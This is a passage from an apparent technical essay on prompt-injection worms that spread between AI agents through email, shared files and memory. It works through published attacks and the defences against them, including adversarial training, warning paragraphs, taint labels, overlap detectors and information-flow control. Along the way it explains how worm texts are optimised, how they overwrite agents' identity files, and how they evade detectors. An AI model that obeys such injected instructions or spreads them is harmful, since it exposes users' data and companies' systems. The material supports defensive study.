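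A worm might fail to cross between companies that use different models, although the evidence is thin. Gu and colleagues tested a population in which half the agents ran LLaVA-1.5 and half ran InstructBLIP. The picture infected almost all of both groups, but they had tuned it to work on both models, so the test does not show what would happen with an attack designed for only one.

Assistants that share a model are also more likely to fail at the same time. If a text works on one employee's assistant, it will probably work on the others, so the outcomes across a thousand assistants are not independent. A vendor's update can raise or lower the transmission probability for all of them on the same day, and an engineer would then have to measure it again.

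Attackers can also raise the probability. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, an AI agent rewrote the attack's instructions, studied the records of each failure and tried again, with people stepping in when it stalled. This continued until the attack survived a second hop both in the simulated groups used for the search and in others held back as a check. The published rates therefore apply to texts that had already been improved until they spread. A company that tests its assistants with an old text will probably measure a lower rate than a determined attacker would achieve.

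An attacker can even change the network. Balthrop and colleagues note that an attacker can switch an email virus from address books to addresses found elsewhere on a machine, which gives the virus different routes. Morris II can't be redirected this way because the application picks the recipients. But an agent with a messaging tool may be able to write to anyone in the company directory. The engineer should draw an arrow from such an agent to everyone it can message, because a record of the people it normally writes to would leave out most of the routes open to a worm.

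## Defences, by the point at which they cut the flow

A defence can act when an agent reads a worm's text, when the text is saved to a data store, when the agent writes a copy, or when the agent sends that copy on. A reliable block at any one of these points would stop the worm even if the others failed. The evidence for these defences comes from laboratory tests, mostly run by the people who proposed them.

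### When the model reads the text

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in the content it reads. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes how the company did this with GPT-Red, the automated attacker that also wrote self-copying injections. OpenAI trained it alongside a group of defending models. GPT-Red controlled part of a file, web page, email or tool result, and earned a reward when its text made a defender fail. The defenders earned a reward for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. As they improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. OpenAI then used the finished attacker to write injections to train GPT-5.6.

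In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol fails one-sixth as often on the company's hardest direct-injection benchmark as its best production model from four months earlier, and fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. OpenAI also says the new model is no less capable and doesn't refuse more legitimate requests.

Neither figure measures indirect injection, which is how a worm arrives, in an email, file or message. If the sixfold fall did carry over to worms, one with a reproduction number of 3 would drop to 0.5 and fade. For indirect injections, OpenAI says only that the model scores above 97% on several benchmarks for browsing and developer tools. The model was also trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so a different attacker might do better than GPT-Red now does. Even a known kind of attack can survive training. One type that GPT-Red's predecessor discovered worked more than 95% of the time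 on GPT-5.1, and OpenAI puts its success rate on GPT-5.6 Sol at "below 10%".

In the public competition, which tested older models, Dziemian and colleagues found that successful attacks on each model kept accumulating at a roughly constant rate as participants made more attempts. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several model families. Tests with human attackers may also understate how vulnerable a model is. When OpenAI rebuilt the competition internally with GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human attackers in 13%.

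Zha and Wang doubt that a better model would solve the problem. Their worm succeeded every time on both models they compared, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and they conclude that the weakness lies mainly in how agents store and reload files. Two small models are weak evidence for this, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped all four action messages in the virus chain, so the choice of model clearly matters. But a company can't choose the models used by the people it writes to, and a vendor's next update may change the company's own model.

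*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) tested a simpler measure called LLM Tagging, which puts the sending agent's name in front of each message so that the next agent can tell a teammate's output from a user's request. Tagging alone lowered the attack's success rate by only 5%, which is unsurprising because a model may still obey a text when it knows where the text came from.

Lee and Tiwari then combined tagging with older defences:

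| Defence added to tagging | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Marking: special symbols set agents' messages apart from the user's | 0% |
| Instruction defence: the prompt tells the agent never to change the user's instructions | 3% |
| Sandwich: the software repeats the user's instructions around each agent's message | 16% |

The 0% may not hold against attacks adapted to the defence. Marking alone also stopped every attack at first, but 76% got through after Lee and Tiwari changed their text to neutralise the symbols. They describe no similar attempt to break the combination. They wrote their attacks by hand for two OpenAI models that are now old, and they acknowledge that automatically generated attacks can get past defences of this type.

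Of the defences with strong results, a short warning takes the least effort. *Mind Viruses* describes a paragraph added to the end of each clean agent's identity file. It explains that some agents carry ideas that try to spread themselves, and that a request to do something and pass it on to the next agent is a sign of one. It tells the agent not to comply and to help stop the spread. The researchers used a model's first draft unchanged, and it stopped all four action messages. Some warned agents also persuaded the infected agent to remove the infectious text from its identity file.

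The researchers then tried to break the defence. For each of the four actions, they had a model rewrite the message over 15 generations, testing more than 150 texts in all. They gave the rewriting model the full conversations, including the warning. No text got past the first hop, and most failed even on the first agent. The most successful one, which used much subtler language about spreading, infected a warned agent about 5% of the time.

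The warning probably works because a worm of this type has to include an explicit instruction to pass it on, and the warning describes exactly that instruction. It protects less well against the payload. In a few cases, a warned agent carried out the requested action and refused only to spread the worm, so an attacker who wanted files deleted on one machine might still succeed.

The retest also covered only Claude Haiku 4.5, and the researchers say that a text designed to make the model disregard its system prompt might get past the warning. They measured only spread, not how often a warned agent refuses harmless requests to do something and tell the next person, such as a note for the following shift. A company would need to know this, because such requests are common in offices. A developer should put the warning in a part of the system prompt that the agent can't change, because agents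 in the virus chain could edit their own identity files, and the hybrid attack on the Moltbook replica overwrote the whole file.

### What enters the store

An email assistant can't retrieve a message that the software never indexed. Cohen and colleagues suggest indexing only mail from approved senders, or only mail that the user has sent or answered. Either rule gives the assistant less context, so its drafts may be less useful or less accurate, though Cohen and colleagues did not test by how much.

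These rules work better against the first email than against later hops. An approved-sender list would keep a stranger's message out of Maria's store. But once her assistant is infected, the worm reaches Tom in a reply from Maria, who is probably on his list. The rule for answered mail is stricter, but Tom may well answer her, and his assistant would then index the message. An attacker who takes over the account of someone Maria knows could also get the first email past her approved-sender list.

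Cohen and colleagues also consider two filters. One rejects very long emails because overrides tend to be long, but attackers can shorten the overrides, and many legitimate emails are long. The other looks for wording typical of known overrides and tends to miss new ones.

Zha and Wang's defence, which they call RTW-A, lets agents save untrusted text but controls what happens when the text comes back. The software labels every file as clean or tainted. A file is tainted if its content came from outside or from an agent that had read untrusted content. The main rule is

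tainted(*f*) and exposed read(*f*) and high-risk permissions → deny.

An agent that can send messages, run commands or change its own configuration isn't allowed to load a tainted file into its input. The rule still permits opaque reads, in which an ordinary program reads the file and returns only a short result. The agent can also load the file after giving up its high-risk permissions.

Files that the software loads automatically need stricter treatment, because writing to one amounts to scheduling a future read. RTW-A handles them in three ways:

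- **Identity and policy files.** The agent can't change these at all. An administrator updates them through a separate, signed process.
- **Notes on the current task.** The agent gets permission to write for a limited period, and the notes can't grant permissions or set lasting rules.
- **Long-term memory.** The agent can only propose an entry. The software accepts it if it fits a fixed format, comes from an allowed source, has a limited scope and little authority, and expires after a set time.

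The last rule would reject an entry telling the agent to add a paragraph to every future message, because free-form instructions don't fit the format. It would also reject many useful notes, and Zha and Wang accept that agents would lose some flexibility.

RTW-A comes with a proof that no worm can complete the sequence of write, exposed read and harmful action while the defence is working. If the worm's text comes back through a tainted file, the main rule blocks the read. If the text arrives from outside for the first time, there is no earlier write to detect, so the software allows the read and then blocks harmful actions. The proof assumes that the software sees every exposed read and every high-risk action, that labels stay attached to files across sessions, that the system starts with correct labels, and that the model can't remove a label itself. An agent with direct access to the file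 system could break the first assumption, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

In tests on one of the three frameworks, RTW-A blocked every attack that Zha and Wang had demonstrated. They write that ordinary work was not disrupted, but they give no figures for completed tasks and leave measuring delay for later.

The main rule could severely limit an email assistant. Nearly everything in Maria's mail store came from someone else, so almost all of it would be tainted. Her assistant could then search the store or send mail unsupervised, but not both in the same session. Morris II relies on doing both, but so does an assistant that answers customers by itself.

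### Comparing the output with the input

Morris II has to appear in both the assistant's input and its output. Cohen and colleagues' detector, the Virtual Donkey, uses this fact. It takes its name from a weapon in the video game *Worms* and works in four steps:

1. The assistant writes a draft as usual.
2. The detector compares the draft with each email in the input, using three standard measures of overlap. One counts shared runs of words, another also accepts partial matches, and the third finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts.
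3. It keeps the highest score on each measure and passes the three scores to a small statistical classifier.
4. If the classifier suspects a worm, the software warns the user, who decides whether to send the draft.

The detector needs no further call to a language model, so it is fast and uses little compute. Asking a second model to judge each message would take more compute and time, and that model would have to read the attacker's text, which might contain instructions for it.

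Cohen and colleagues built the classifier from 10,000 drafts based on Enron mail, half of them with the worm in the input. They used 70% of the drafts for training and 30% for testing. On the test drafts, the detector had a true-positive rate of 1.0, meaning that it caught every worm, and a false-positive rate of 0.015, or about one false alarm in 66 normal emails. They then tried it on worms and emails that it had not seen in training:

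| Test | Worms caught, default setting | False alarms, default setting | False alarms if it must catch every worm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron mail, same worm as in training | 100% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| Enron mail, 20 new overrides | 98.8% | 2.6% | 48.6% |
| Enron mail, worm that adds a phishing link | 99.3% | 1.3% | 82.2% |
| Enron mail, worm that adds advertising | 99.9% | 1.6% | 87.7% |
| Enron mail, worm that makes the assistant write like a cowboy | 100% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
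| Hillary Clinton's mail, same worm as in training | 93.6% | 12.3% | 86.4% |

The published rate of one false alarm in 66 therefore holds only for the same worm and the same kind of mail as in training. In most of the other tests, catching the last few worms would mean flagging about half or more of all normal drafts. That column may overstate the problem, because Cohen and colleagues labelled a draft as infected whenever they had put the worm in the input. Some of the missed drafts may contain no copy of the worm and be harmless.

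The results on Clinton's emails from her time as US Secretary of State are the best guide to how the detector would work in a new organisation. If users deleted every draft it flagged, only 6.4% of infected drafts would be sent. That would cut a worm's reproduction number from 10 to 0.64, which is below 1, so the outbreak would die out even though the detector missed some infected drafts.

False alarms make users less likely to do this. If Maria's assistant drafts 10 emails a day, a rate of 1.5% gives her about one false alarm a week, while 12.3% gives her more than one a day. Real worms would presumably be rare. If one draft in 1,000 were infected, even the lower rate would produce about 15 false alarms for each real one, and Maria might soon start clicking past the warnings. The software could instead hold flagged drafts for a specialist, but that would delay ordinary mail.

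Cohen and colleagues did not test the detector against an attacker who knows how it works, though a real attacker would look for wording that it misses. They describe it as making attacks harder, not as preventing them. A worm that changes its wording but keeps its meaning would leave little overlap to measure, and Zha and Wang's text optimiser already looks for such worms. The *AgentWorm* attack can spread by recommending a link or an add-on, and the recommendation might be too short to raise the score much.

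### Blocking the send

The defences so far try to keep the model from reading, obeying or repeating the text. A company can also assume that the model has obeyed and limit what it is able to do. The simplest way is to take away permissions. Zha and Wang tried this on one framework:

| Permissions | Does the infection persist? | Does the worm spread? |
|---|---|---|
| All permissions | Yes | Yes |
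| No messages | Yes | No |
| No file writes | No | Yes |
| Neither | No | No |

Removing only one permission leaves half of the problem, while removing both stops the worm but also stops the agent from doing most of what its owner wanted it for. Permissions of this kind apply equally to messages the user asked for and messages the attacker asked for.

Information-flow control makes that distinction by tracking where content came from. The software outside the model attaches a label to each piece of content, and anything the model writes gets the lowest level of trust among its inputs:

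trust(*y*) = min(trust(*x*₁), …, trust(*x*ₙ)).

Suppose Maria's assistant uses the second layer of RTW-A, which works on this principle.

1. An email arrives from outside, and the software labels it untrusted.
2. The assistant retrieves the email for a draft. The software marks the whole session as contaminated, whether or not the email contains an attack.
3. The model follows the worm's instructions and writes an infected reply. The reply is labelled untrusted too.
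4. The model asks to send the reply. The software checks the session's label, finds that sending is a high-risk action, and refuses or asks Maria to approve it.
5. The session stays contaminated until the software clears the context or an outside check, such as a program that validates a date, releases a particular result.

The model never has to recognise the attack, so better wording doesn't help the attacker. The software still lets a contaminated assistant summarise, sort and analyse. But the rule also applies to harmless mail, so Maria would have to approve every reply based on an outside email. She might approve them without reading them, and the defence would then depend on her attention again.

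Two systems from 2025 try to reduce this drawback by keeping untrusted text away from the model that makes the decisions. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, CaMeL. Suppose Maria asks her assistant to find the delivery date in a supplier's email and send it to Tom. A planning model receives only her request and writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the date and sends it to Tom. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the date. The software runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks whether Tom may receive the date before sending it. An instruction hidden in the email can make the second model return a wrong date, but it can't add a recipient or a step, because the planning model never reads the email.

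CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that face prompt injection, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The loss is modest but affects particular kinds of work. For example, a request to "do what Tom's email asks" is hard to plan without reading the email.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, which gives content one label for whether it is trustworthy and another for who may see it. When a tool returns untrusted text, the software can store the text in a variable and give the planning model only the variable's name. If the planner needs a fact from the text, an isolated model can answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no, that cannot carry an attacker's instructions. The planner becomes contaminated only if it reads the text itself, and the software then blocks actions that require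 trusted input. As with CaMeL, tasks are most likely to fail when untrusted free text has to determine the next action.

Both systems should defend well against worms that need the agent to do something the user didn't ask for, such as editing its startup file or messaging a stranger. Morris II is harder to stop because it travels in a reply that the user asked for. If a CaMeL program used the second model to write a paragraph from old emails and then sent that paragraph to Tom, Maria would have requested every step. The worm would get through unless a policy also stopped untrusted free text from going out, and such a policy would affect much of her ordinary mail. The most reliable exception to it is for values in a fixed form, such as dates and prices, because they have no room for a worm.

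### Cells, rate limits and restarts

Some tools for containing outages can also help against worms. Dividing a service into cells, for example, limits a worm only if agents in one cell can't read text from another. Suppose a company has 1,000 assistants in five cells of 200. If no free text crosses between cells, a worm that starts in one can infect at most 200 assistants. A single company-wide mailing list raises the limit to 1,000, even if the cells share no servers. Engineers would therefore have to draw the cell boundaries on the data-flow graph and let only fixed-format values cross them.

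Rate limits slow a worm. In the earlier example, Maria's assistant sent 10 emails a day and caused 0.2 new infections a day, so *R* reached 1 on the fifth day. If the company let the assistant send only two emails a day without approval, *R* would take 25 days to reach 1. If someone cleaned her mailbox after 10 days, *R* would be 2 without the limit and 0.4 with it. The limit would stop the outbreak, but only because someone cleaned the mailbox before the 25th day.

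A sending limit should count recipients rather than messages, because one email to a large list can infect many people. A limit on new recipients would slow a worm that writes to strangers, but would hardly affect Morris II, which spreads among people who already correspond.

For agents that reload files on a schedule, the interval between checks determines how fast a worm can spread. Zha and Wang warn that with short intervals, a worm could reach every connected agent within minutes. If each hop has to wait for the next check, three hops take at most 90 minutes with checks every 30 minutes, and up to 18 hours with checks every six hours. A longer interval gives staff more time to react but slows the agent's normal work.

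Restarting an infected agent doesn't help while the injected text remains in its store. It may do harm, because the OpenClaw worm runs its payload when a new session loads the startup file. Rolling back the software doesn't help either if the old version reads the same files. Restoring the files from a backup made before the infection can work, but it loses everything saved since, and the next infected message can reinfect the agent. Switching the agents off is more useful than restarting them, because they can't copy anything while staff clean the stores.

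### Cleaning up by tracing copies

Deleting the first infected email leaves all the copies in place. Måløy's Word worm, for example, kept spreading after the original document was gone. Searching for the worm's exact words can miss copies that a model has reworded. Tracing everything agents wrote after reading an infected item is more reliable.

Let *D*₀ contain the first known infected item. Then

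*D*ₖ₊₁ = *D*ₖ ∪ {every item that an agent wrote with an item from *D*ₖ in its input}.

Engineers repeat the step until the set stops growing. The result is similar to *W*(*s*), the set of places a worm could reach, but it is usually much smaller because it is based only on reads and writes that actually happened, in the order they happened.

The method needs a record of which items were in the model's input for each output. RTW-A's labels provide part of this, because they mark everything a contaminated agent writes as tainted. But an "untrusted" label alone is too broad for clean-up. Suppose B's assistant has written 100 drafts since the infected email arrived, all based on outside mail, and the email was in the input for 20 of them. The label would mark all 100, but a record of individual sources would narrow the search to those 20. If the agent also keeps a memory or a long conversation,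 engineers have to include every later draft that drew on either.

With such records, a company could clean up in this order:

1. Stop the affected agents from sending messages and writing to shared files.
2. Trace the copies forwards from the earliest infected item, and backwards to check whether that item was really the first.
3. Remove or isolate every copy, including those in sent mail, search indexes, memory files and backups.
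4. Repair what the payload did. Staff may have to change stolen passwords or correct the figures in an altered report, because removing the worm's text doesn't undo its effects.
5. Tell outside recipients which messages to look for.
6. Add a defence against the worm, then restart the agents together.

The last step matters because a partial clean-up may not last. *Mind Viruses* points out that once a large share of agents carries a worm, a company has to reset most of them at once, or the worm will spread back from the rest. Suppose a company cleans 95 of 100 infected assistants, and each infected assistant then infects one more a day. The remaining five infections become 80 in four days. A defence that makes the cleaned assistants resistant, such as the warning paragraph, would prevent this if it works on the company's model.

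A company can trace the worm only within its own systems. In the example with three assistants, the company can warn the supplier and remove the shared document *D*, but if C has already made a copy, only the supplier can find it. Until the supplier does, C could send the worm back to B in an ordinary email.
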